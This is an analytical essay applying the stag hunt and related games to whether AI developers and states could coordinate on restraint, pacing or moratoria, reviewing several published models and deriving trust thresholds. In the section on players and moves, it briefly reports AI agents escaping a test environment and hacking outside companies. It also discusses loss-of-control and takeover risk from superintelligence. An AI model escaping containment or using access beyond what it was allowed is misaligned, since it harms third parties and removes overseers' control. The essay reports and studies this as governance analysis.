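# Stag Hunts and Coordination Failure in AI Governance

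## The stag hunt and the terms of the problem

A stag hunt is a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperating is worth the risk only for those who expect the others to do the same. Game theorists also call it the assurance game or the trust dilemma. It bears on whether the companies and countries that build the most capable AI systems would hold back if each could count on the others to hold back too.

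The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*, published in 1755. Rousseau imagines early people hunting a deer together. Each knows that he must stay at his post, but when a hare runs past one of them, he chases it, with little concern that his companions will lose the deer. Rousseau attributes this to shortsightedness, because the hunters understand a shared undertaking only as far as it serves their immediate interest and give no thought even to the next day.

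Later writers kept Rousseau's hunt but explained its failure differently. In the modern version, the hare tempts even farsighted hunters because they cannot be sure that the others will stay. Vanderschraaf (2008), in *The Informal Game Theory in Hume's Account of Convention*, traces this way of reading the classics of political philosophy to the 1960s, and counts the philosopher David Lewis among those who began it. Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, wanted to explain how people can share a convention, such as the meaning of a word, without ever having agreed to it. He starts from situations in which each person has to act on what he expects the others to do. His eleven examples include a telephone call that cuts off, the choice of which side of the road to drive on, and Rousseau's hunt. In his version of the hunt, the hunters are in a wilderness without food. They can catch rabbits separately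 and eat badly, or catch stags together and eat well. If even one deserts, the stag gets away, so each should stay only if nobody else will desert.

Before Lewis, David Hume offered the first systematic analysis of social conventions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). His best-known example is two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised anything. Brian Skyrms treats this as another stag hunt, since a man who rows alone wastes his effort. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) called the game a prototype of the social contract. Life without the contract must be stable, or leaving it would pose no problem, and life under the contract must be stable too, or it would not last. Working for the new arrangement carries a risk, while staying put carries none. Skyrms saw the same structure in any reform of the contract that would benefit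 everyone, where keeping the status quo corresponds to hunting hare. An agreement to limit AI development might be a reform of that kind.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

Two players each choose whether to restrain or race without knowing what the other will choose. A player who restrains accepts an agreed limit on frontier AI development, meaning work on models that are among the most capable in existence or close to them. A player who races develops as fast as possible. Restraining corresponds to hunting the stag, and racing to hunting the hare. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first.

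| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anyone's real stakes. Lewis asked only that such figures be "rough indications of strength of preference". In general, a player's payoff is called R when both restrain (here 4), T when it races alone (3), P when both race (2) and S when it restrains alone (0).

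A player's best reply is the move that gives it the highest payoff against a given move by the other player. If the other player restrains, restraining brings 4 and racing brings 3. If the other player races, restraining brings 0 and racing brings 2. The best reply is therefore always to match the other player's move. An equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing its own move alone. The table has two equilibria in pure moves, where neither player leaves its choice to chance. In one, both players restrain, and in the other, both race. The cells where one restrains and the other races are not equilibria, because either player would gain by switching to match the other.

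Mutual restraint gives each player a payoff of 4, while mutual racing gives each 2, so game theorists call mutual restraint the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Lewis describes an equilibrium as a combination of choices in which nobody regrets his own choice after learning how the others chose. A developer that raced against a racing rival has no such regret, even though both would have preferred mutual restraint.

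In the older version of the game, which Skyrms presents first, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone is worth 0, so T equals P in the notation above. Skyrms then allows that a hare might be worth a little more when the other hunter hunts stag, since the two no longer compete for hares, and still counts the game as a stag hunt. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) covers both versions with the condition R > T ≥ P > S.

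The running payoffs set T above P because a developer racing alone would have no equally fast rival to share the market with. Lewis calls a combination of actions a "coordination equilibrium" only if no one would have been better off had any one person, whether himself or somebody else, acted differently. Mutual restraint meets this definition. Mutual racing meets it in the older version but not here, because even a player set on racing has a reason to want its rival to switch to restraint, which would raise the racing player's payoff from 2 to 3.

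### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability that one player assigns to the other choosing restraint. That player can then compare what each move is worth on average.

Restraining brings 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise:

4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Racing brings 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise:

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraining is worthwhile when 4p is at least 2 + p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves 3p ≥ 2, so p must be at least 2/3. This threshold is the critical belief, written p*, the lowest probability of the other's restraint at which restraining is worthwhile. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give

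p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Compared with racing, a player who restrains loses P − S (here 2) if the other races and gains R − T (here 1) if the other restrains. Restraint therefore risks 2 to gain 1, which makes sense only if the odds that the other will restrain are at least two to one.

The trust a hunter needs depends on the payoffs. With the older payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the threshold is 3/4. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, applies this threshold to a whole population, where stag hunters take over only if they make up more than 75 percent at the start. Lewis had already shown how the threshold varies. In one of his examples, a person should do his part if he is more than 0.5 confident that the other will do the same. In another, where acting alone means a loss of 26, he needs more than 0.9 confidence, and at 0.8 he would do better to hedge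 and give up the chance of cooperation.

Two players who both want the stag can therefore each sensibly hunt hare. Suppose two developers would both prefer mutual restraint, and each puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60 percent. Each then expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This can happen without either misreading the table or wishing the other harm. One developer may even be certain that its rival would like mutual restraint, but still suspect that the rival does not trust it enough to hold back. A player with no idea what to expect, who treats the other's two moves as equally likely, also does better by racing (2.5 against 2), which is why theorists call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium.

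People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as expected, though less uniformly. Skyrms cites a series of experiments in which hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier experiments with a new one and finds that participants do not necessarily choose the stag. These results suggest that when everyone can see a better outcome, it helps them coordinate but does not guarantee that they will.

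### Players and moves in AI development

The most important players here are frontier developers (the companies training the most capable models) and the states that host or compete with them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also includes universities, open-source communities and companies that only deploy AI, and gives all of them the same choice between restraining and advancing. It sensibly cautions that grouping such different actors together does not establish that one set of payoffs fits them all. A company stands to lose customers and revenue, while a state worries about its strategic position. Companies in the same country also have a government that could bind their rivals, whereas states have no government above them.

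The mildest form of restraint is testing before release. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory tests of AI for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's essay behind that report, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opens with the worry that political institutions move far more slowly than the technology. Testing delays a developer and may keep a product off the market, but the developer can keep building.

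Pacing, a term that came into use in 2026, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They were not yet asking for a slowdown. They wanted an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

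A moratorium, the strictest form, halts some kind of development for a time. Individual companies have paused briefly on their own. After OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. He later added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. A pause after an accident is very different from a standing limit, which rivals may or may not share.

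*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), helps explain why restraining alone would be the worst outcome. The obstacle to restraint is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. In the paper's model of two competing firms, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more capable firm has outrun the progress of safety work. A firm that stops while its rival continues therefore loses profit, and it gains safety only until the rival catches up and moves past it. After that, it faces the danger of the race as well as the lost profit. Firms in the model can choose any speed between a full stop and the maximum, which is more realistic than the table's two moves. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might extend to competition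 between the United States and China.

### Coordination failure and conflict of interest

A coordination failure occurs when players settle in one equilibrium even though they would all prefer another. Two developers who both race in the table above are in this position. They can do better without new incentives if each is confident enough that the other will restrain, and once both restrain, neither gains by racing again.

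If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing becomes the best reply to restraint (5 against 4) as well as to racing (2 against 0). Both players still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because even a player who is certain the other will restrain does better by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which, as Skyrms puts it, a player who cooperates "is choosing less rather than more". The obstacle is now a conflict of interest. The players have no better equilibrium to move to, so mutual restraint will hold only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

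A stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when T reaches R. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality* sets R at 3 and raises T from 1 to 5, so the game changes when T reaches 3. In the running example the change comes at 4, and the critical belief rises steeply as T approaches it, from 2/3 when T is 3 to 0.8 when T is 3.5 and about 0.95 when T is 3.9. A stag hunt close to the border requires so much trust that in practice it may be hardly easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

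Axios described the AI companies' position in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Amodei and other heads of AI companies have since expressed support for pacing. This support does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because in both that game and the stag hunt, a player prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and can sincerely ask for it. The games differ in how a developer would act if it were sure that its rivals were holding back.

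## Whether the AI race is a stag hunt

Two developers or two states are in a stag hunt if each does better by restraining when the other restrains (R > T) and by racing when the other races (P > S). Reversing either inequality produces a different game. The sample payoffs below only illustrate each ordering.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Sample R, T, P, S |
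|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Restrain | Race | 4, 3, 2, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | 4, 5, 2, 0 |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | 2, 5, 4, 0 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | 4, 5, 0, 2 |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Restrain | Restrain | 4, 3, 0, 2 |

Two companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma if both wanted more time for testing but each expected to take most of the market by releasing first. Deadlock looks the same from outside because both sides race, but in a deadlock both prefer racing to a shared pause. A government that expected advanced AI to bring cures and economic growth at little risk would regard even a shared pause as a loss, so proof that the other side would pause too would not change its mind.

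The AI race would be a game of chicken if the world could probably survive one hurried AI project but not two at once. Each side would want to be the only one racing, and would hold back only if convinced that the other would race. In a game of harmony, restraint is best whatever the other side does. A state would see the race this way if it thought that uncontrolled AI would destroy it no matter who built it, and that each additional project made this more likely. It would then hold back without any assurance that others would do the same.

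Anyone who calls the AI race a stag hunt therefore has to show that R exceeds T, which means that a company or state would choose not to race even if its rivals held back.

### Whether winning alone is worse than restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this case for states. They argue against the proposal that the United States should build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. They accept two assumptions that they think the proposal needs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage so decisive that even a nuclear-armed rival could no longer deter it. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing risks war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power,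 and a state should prefer mutual restraint to all of these.

The argument about war starts from nuclear deterrence, which keeps a nuclear-armed state safe as long as it can strike back after an attack. If an American superintelligence could take that ability away, China or Russia would have reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but the buildings, energy use and staff would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt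 and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

This premise is open to challenge. An attack on American data centers could bring nuclear retaliation, which Katzke and Futerman concede would threaten the attacker as much as letting the project finish, so their argument depends on the attacker believing it can keep the fighting limited. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. Even a real prospect of war may not encourage restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes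 the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

Loss of control is a risk of this kind. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI would give a state a decisive advantage, loss of control is both worse and more likely, though they do not estimate its probability. A system that could defeat every army would also endanger the state that built it. To provide that advantage, its abilities would have to grow too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and methods of control would have to keep pace. A race also draws money and researchers away from work on control.

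One objection is that speed may not add to the danger. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that it does, but note that the players' choices could change if it does not. A government may also believe that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, and conclude that winning is the safest course. Superintelligence could still be dangerous if either objection is right, but both weaken the argument that this danger makes racing worse for a country than holding back.

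The premise about power is that whoever controlled a system that could subdue foreign armies, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, could also subdue opponents at home. An American victory in the race might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has made a prominent case for racing, hopes that the country can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. They doubt that constitutional checks could hold against so much power. A more serious problem is that their argument assumes states care about survival, and a state can survive the end of its democracy. The premise gives citizens a better reason for restraint than it gives the officials who decide whether to race, because those officials might expect to hold the new power themselves, and an authoritarian government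 already faces few checks.

If the premises hold, the remaining question is how much trust restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game, which they call a trust dilemma, with payoffs that match their description if the column player's payoff comes first: R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. The critical belief is then 1/9, so a state should restrain itself even if it thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the other will race. They therefore believe that an agreement could survive with far from perfect compliance checks.

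In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. This is also a stag hunt, since the United States would gain nothing by building if China were certain to abstain. The required trust rises from 11 to 90 percent because holding back while China builds is so much worse here, relative to the danger of building.

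### Whether racing pays whatever the others do

A move dominates when it is the best reply to everything the other side might do. Several writers believe that racing dominates in AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), quotes two of them before disagreeing. Aschenbrenner expects any arms control agreement to be unstable, because a country could break out of it easily and its rival might then fall behind for good. Hunter Ash argues that AI cannot produce the kind of deterrence that nuclear weapons do. A country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve and retaliate if attacked. But if it has agreed not to build superintelligence and its rival builds one in secret, it has no way to retaliate. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

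Much of this concerns S, the payoff for restraining alone. When S is very low, restraint requires more trust, but racing dominates only if it is also the better choice against a rival that is holding back. Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it. If the incentive is real, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The fear also occurs in a stag hunt, where better information about the rival could relieve it. Katja Grace doubts that the incentive is real, writing in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

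The LessWrong post uses a simple model to test the incentive to race. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Barring catastrophe, a side that builds alone wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. Losing is as bad as winning is good. If either side builds, catastrophe happens instead with probability d. Suppose catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good. Building alone is then worse than nobody building when d exceeds 1/(1 + k). Ash's 50 percent threshold is correct if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, both Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible in principle.

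Near the threshold where mutual restraint becomes possible, it requires almost complete trust. In this model, the critical belief, meaning the lowest probability of the other player restraining at which a player would also restrain, is (1 − d)/(dk). With d at 10 percent and k at 9, it equals 1, so a player would restrain only if it were certain the other would too. Catastrophe has to be 18 times as bad as victory is good before the required probability falls to one half. The post recognizes that verification and assurance are the hard part, but its percentages only show where the game becomes a stag hunt, which is not enough to make restraint a reasonable bet.

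*The Tragedy of Productivity* offers a more systematic case for dominance. It defines a "structural tragedy" by five conditions:

- There are several independent players.
- Each chooses between restraint and advance, and one player's advance harms the others.
- Advancing dominates restraint.
- Everyone would prefer universal restraint to universal advance.
- Serious obstacles prevent enforcement.

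If all five hold, the only equilibrium is for every developer to race. The argument that racing is the dominant strategy in AI is that a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market if its competitors hold back, while one that holds back may disappear if its competitors accelerate.

The framework's claim that racing is dominant is hard to reconcile with its claim that everyone would prefer universal restraint. A developer that expects to win might prefer a race, so the paper argues that a hurried winner will probably deploy an unsafe system, which makes the expected value of winning "negative even for the victor". But if winning has negative expected value, a developer has no reason to race when others are holding back, and racing is no longer dominant. The paper acknowledges in its own proof that without dominance, universal restraint can be an equilibrium. Its treatment of bank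 runs has a similar problem. It counts them as a case of dominance but describes depositors who gain by withdrawing "if others might withdraw", which is how people behave in a stag hunt.

The paper allows that some players may ignore existential risk or believe that they can control advanced AI. For them, racing may well be the dominant strategy, and the collective loss is mainly duplicated research and wasted investment. So the framework describes developers who discount catastrophe better than it describes those who take it seriously.

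### Models that put a price on catastrophe

The best-known early model of the AI race capped how bad a catastrophe could be, so whether players took catastrophe seriously did not matter much in the early theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. Because e cannot exceed 1, a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's success at maximum enmity, which is also worth 0.

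In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 each choose a safety level of one half if neither knows its own or the other's capability. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, or 80 percent with five teams. If the two teams learn how capable they both are, the chance rises to two thirds, because teams that discover they are close in capability cut more corners. Halving the enmity between two uninformed teams removes the danger. The model explains how competition reduces safety, but it doesn't test whether mutual restraint could be an equilibrium, because its teams cannot decline to race and none of them fears disaster more than total defeat.

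In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues examine whether the race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stag hunt. They define AGI as AI able to substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war.

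Accelerating therefore improves a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain in its chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, and the formula for the critical belief becomes

p* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are in a stag hunt that requires a trust of 2/3, the same as in the running example. If c is 4, the required trust falls to 1/2. Despite the report's title, the race in its model is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from accelerating exceeds the danger, and a stag hunt if the danger is greater.

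This model never produces harmony, however large c becomes, because the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country already faces the full danger, so accelerating too adds no further loss and improves its chance of being first. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium even when both countries expect ruin. Abraham and colleagues point out that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

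Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find more possibilities. In their model, two states either race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1. Four variables determine the rest:

- **The capability gap** is the lead of the stronger state, called the frontrunner, over the weaker one, called the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
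- **The cost of lost control**, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can exceed 1.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins after pausing never causes a catastrophe, and a state that wins after racing causes one with a probability of 15 percent. To justify this figure, they cite surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control. The surveys give some idea of how worried researchers are, but they don't measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, and Roussel and colleagues attribute all of the risk to racing.

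The model's pause is also milder than the word "moratorium" suggests. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. The states are therefore choosing between careful and hurried development, and the model does not cover a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if the other pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it pauses even if the other races. Let q be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ, which measures the boost from racing. The appendix's formulas then become

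cooperation threshold = (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−B)) q − 1

unilateral threshold = (0.85W / 0.15)(e^B − 1) q − 1

The thresholds' positions define four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it.

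For two equally strong states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.59, a stag hunt from there to about 8.86, and harmony above that. With W at 0.7, the loser still gets something, so there is less reason to race, and the stag hunt runs from about 0.81 to 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while W stays at 1 lowers the top of the stag hunt range further, to about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formulas one state always wins, so σ measures how much luck is involved in the race. The result makes sense on that reading, since a state has less to gain from racing if speed hardly affects who wins.

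They conclude that a moratorium may soon be in states' own interest because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows growing alarm, but C measures the harm of catastrophe relative to the value of victory. Governments that come to see AI as powerful enough to be dangerous may also value victory more, so C could stay the same.

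### How much danger a second racer adds

In both of these models, a second racer adds little or nothing to the danger. In the RAND model, the cost does not change. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with equal states and σ at 0.1, the probability of catastrophe rises from about 12 percent if one state races to 15 percent if both do. The increase is small because only the winner's safety counts. A small example shows how much depends on this assumption. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk.

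Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0, mutual restraint 0.5 and a catastrophe −C. A player that races alone always wins unless catastrophe strikes, which happens with a probability of 15 percent. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. The payoffs are

R = 0.5

T = 0.85 − 0.15C

P = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2C = 0.4 − 0.2C

S = −0.15C

R exceeds T when C is above 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33. P exceeds S when 0.05C is below 0.4, so when C is below 8. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 2.33, a stag hunt when C is between 2.33 and 8, and harmony when C is above 8. Deadlock does not occur, because mutual restraint is worth 0.5 and P cannot exceed 0.4. It would occur if a player valued mutual restraint at only 0.3 and put C below 0.5.

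Within the stag hunt, the required trust falls quickly as C rises. It is about 0.92 when C is 2.5, 0.71 when C is 3, 0.44 when C is 4 and 0.15 when C is 6. Two players who agree that they are in a stag hunt may therefore need almost complete trust in each other or hardly any, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

Now suppose that each racer independently has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.85², or 27.75 percent. Two racers might also make each other more reckless, raising the probability to 35 percent. The table shows which game results at each level of joint risk, with the risk from a single racer fixed at 15 percent.

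| Risk if both race | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | C below 2.33 | C above 2.33 | Never | Never |
| 20% | C below 2.33 | C from 2.33 to 8 | Never | C above 8 |
| 27.75% | C below 2.33 | C from 2.33 to 2.83 | Never | C above 2.83 |
| 35% | C below 1.63 | Never | C from 1.63 to 2.33 | C above 2.33 |

The first row reproduces the pattern in the RAND model, where no catastrophe is bad enough to make a player hold back alone. As the joint risk grows, joining a race becomes more dangerous and the range of the stag hunt shrinks. It disappears when the joint risk reaches 30 percent, double the risk from one racer. Beyond that point, a player whose rival is racing may do better to stay out, which creates chicken at moderate values of C and harmony at high ones. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they base this conclusion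 on a cost that does not depend on the number of racers.

The AI race is most likely to be a stag hunt if one reckless project is nearly as dangerous as two. That condition is plausible for loss of control if the first superintelligence prevents any other from appearing, as the LessWrong post assumes. It is less plausible for accidents and misuse, because each additional project adds its own chance of failure.

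### When the players are in different games

So far, both players have faced the same payoffs, but in practice they may disagree about C. Abraham and colleagues assume that the players share an assessment of benefits and risks, and they name differing perceptions as one limitation of their model. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports such differences in RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who believed that AGI gives an advantage to whoever gets it first wanted a more aggressive response.

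In the example with a joint risk of 20 percent, suppose that one player puts C at 1 and the other at 4. The player at 1 is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever it expects the other to do. The player at 4 is in a stag hunt and would restrain if it expected the other to do the same. If it knows the other player's estimate, it has to race as well. Both would have preferred mutual restraint to mutual racing, but promises and inspections can't help as long as the less worried player would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Achieving restraint would require changing that player's estimate of the danger or making racing less attractive.

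A very worried player can do even worse. If the second player puts C at 10, its game is harmony, and it restrains itself even though it expects the other to race. The less worried player then races alone and expects a payoff of 0.7, compared with 0.5 from mutual restraint. The worried player has chosen the less bad option by its own standards, but its restraint also removes any pressure on its rival to agree to a limit.

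Players of unequal strength can have different preferences even if they agree about C. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability. If C is 2, two equally capable states are in a stag hunt. If one leads by 0.1, it still has the preferences of a stag hunter, but the laggard now has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would probably lose if both paused. Both end up racing. If the lead grows to 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races anyway. A leader may therefore sincerely call for a pause and find no partner, because the pause that protects its lead would make the laggard's disadvantage permanent.

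Players can also be in the same game without knowing it. Suppose both put C at 4, so that each would restrain if it saw at least a 44 percent chance that the other would too. A rival that put C below 2.33 would race in any case. If each believes there is only a 40 percent chance that the other's estimate is above 2.33, neither can put the chance of restraint higher than 40 percent. Both will therefore race, even though both would have been willing to hold back.

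## How doubt about others defeats a better outcome

When a game has two equilibria, players need a way to tell which one to expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). In the running example, payoff dominance selects mutual restraint, but risk dominance selects the other equilibrium because a player loses more by being the only one to leave it.

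A player who leaves mutual restraint loses 1 (R − T), and a player who leaves mutual racing loses 2 (P − S). Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses, which gives 1 for restraint and 4 for racing, so mutual racing is risk-dominant. The test of even odds gives the same result, because racing is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to race or restrain whenever P − S is larger than R − T. Restraint would become risk-dominant if S rose above 1 or R rose above 5.

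It is not obvious that sensible players should follow risk dominance. They would agree on restraint if they could talk, and since both know this, perhaps they can both choose restraint without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reply in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that this argument comes close to assuming that the players choose as a group. Their counterexample is a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both of you gain if both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 percent sure that the stranger will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though Harsanyi later reversed the order.

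### Doubts about doubts

Restraint can fail even when neither player doubts what the other wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either may then fire in self-defense. Schelling calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

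The running payoffs show how such a doubt spreads. Suppose developer A is certain that developer B wants mutual restraint, but sees a 40 percent chance that B distrusts A and will race for that reason. A then puts the chance of B's restraint at 60 percent at most, which is below the two thirds A needs to hold back, so A races. Suppose instead that B trusts A's intentions, but sees a 40 percent chance that A is reasoning this way. B then races too. If A sees a 40 percent chance that B is reasoning like this about A, A has another reason to race. At every step, a doubt of more than one third is enough to make a developer race, however far that doubt is from any real hostility.

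Common knowledge would stop this, since each player would know that both are willing, know that both know it, and so on without end. A weaker condition called common p-belief, proposed by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, can also work. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes how it replaces certainty at each level with a probability of at least p. With the payoffs in the running example, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if each player is at least two-thirds confident that both are willing, at least two-thirds confident that both have this confidence, and so on.

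### Confirmations that never suffice

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that two players can confirm each other's messages and still not get close enough to common knowledge to coordinate. The players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which.

In an adapted version of the example, A's tests reveal whether frontier models are dangerous, with both answers equally likely beforehand. If the models are safe, each developer does best by racing, whatever the other does. If they are dangerous, the payoffs used earlier apply, and A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1 percent chance of failing. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

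1. If A learns that the models are safe, it races.
2. If B hears nothing, it is about 99 percent sure that the models are safe, so it races.
3. If A sends a message and gets no reply, either the message failed or the reply did. The message is slightly more likely to be at fault (50.25 percent), because a reply can fail only if the message arrived. If the message failed, B races. A can therefore put B's restraint at no more than 49.75 percent, and it races.
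4. If B confirms and hears nothing more, it has the same problem. Its confirmation probably failed, in which case A races, so B does too.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. Both developers still race after twenty messages, even though both know of the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels. The argument works only because restraint requires more than even odds. If the critical belief were 40 percent, the 49.75 percent in the third step would be enough, and restraint could survive.

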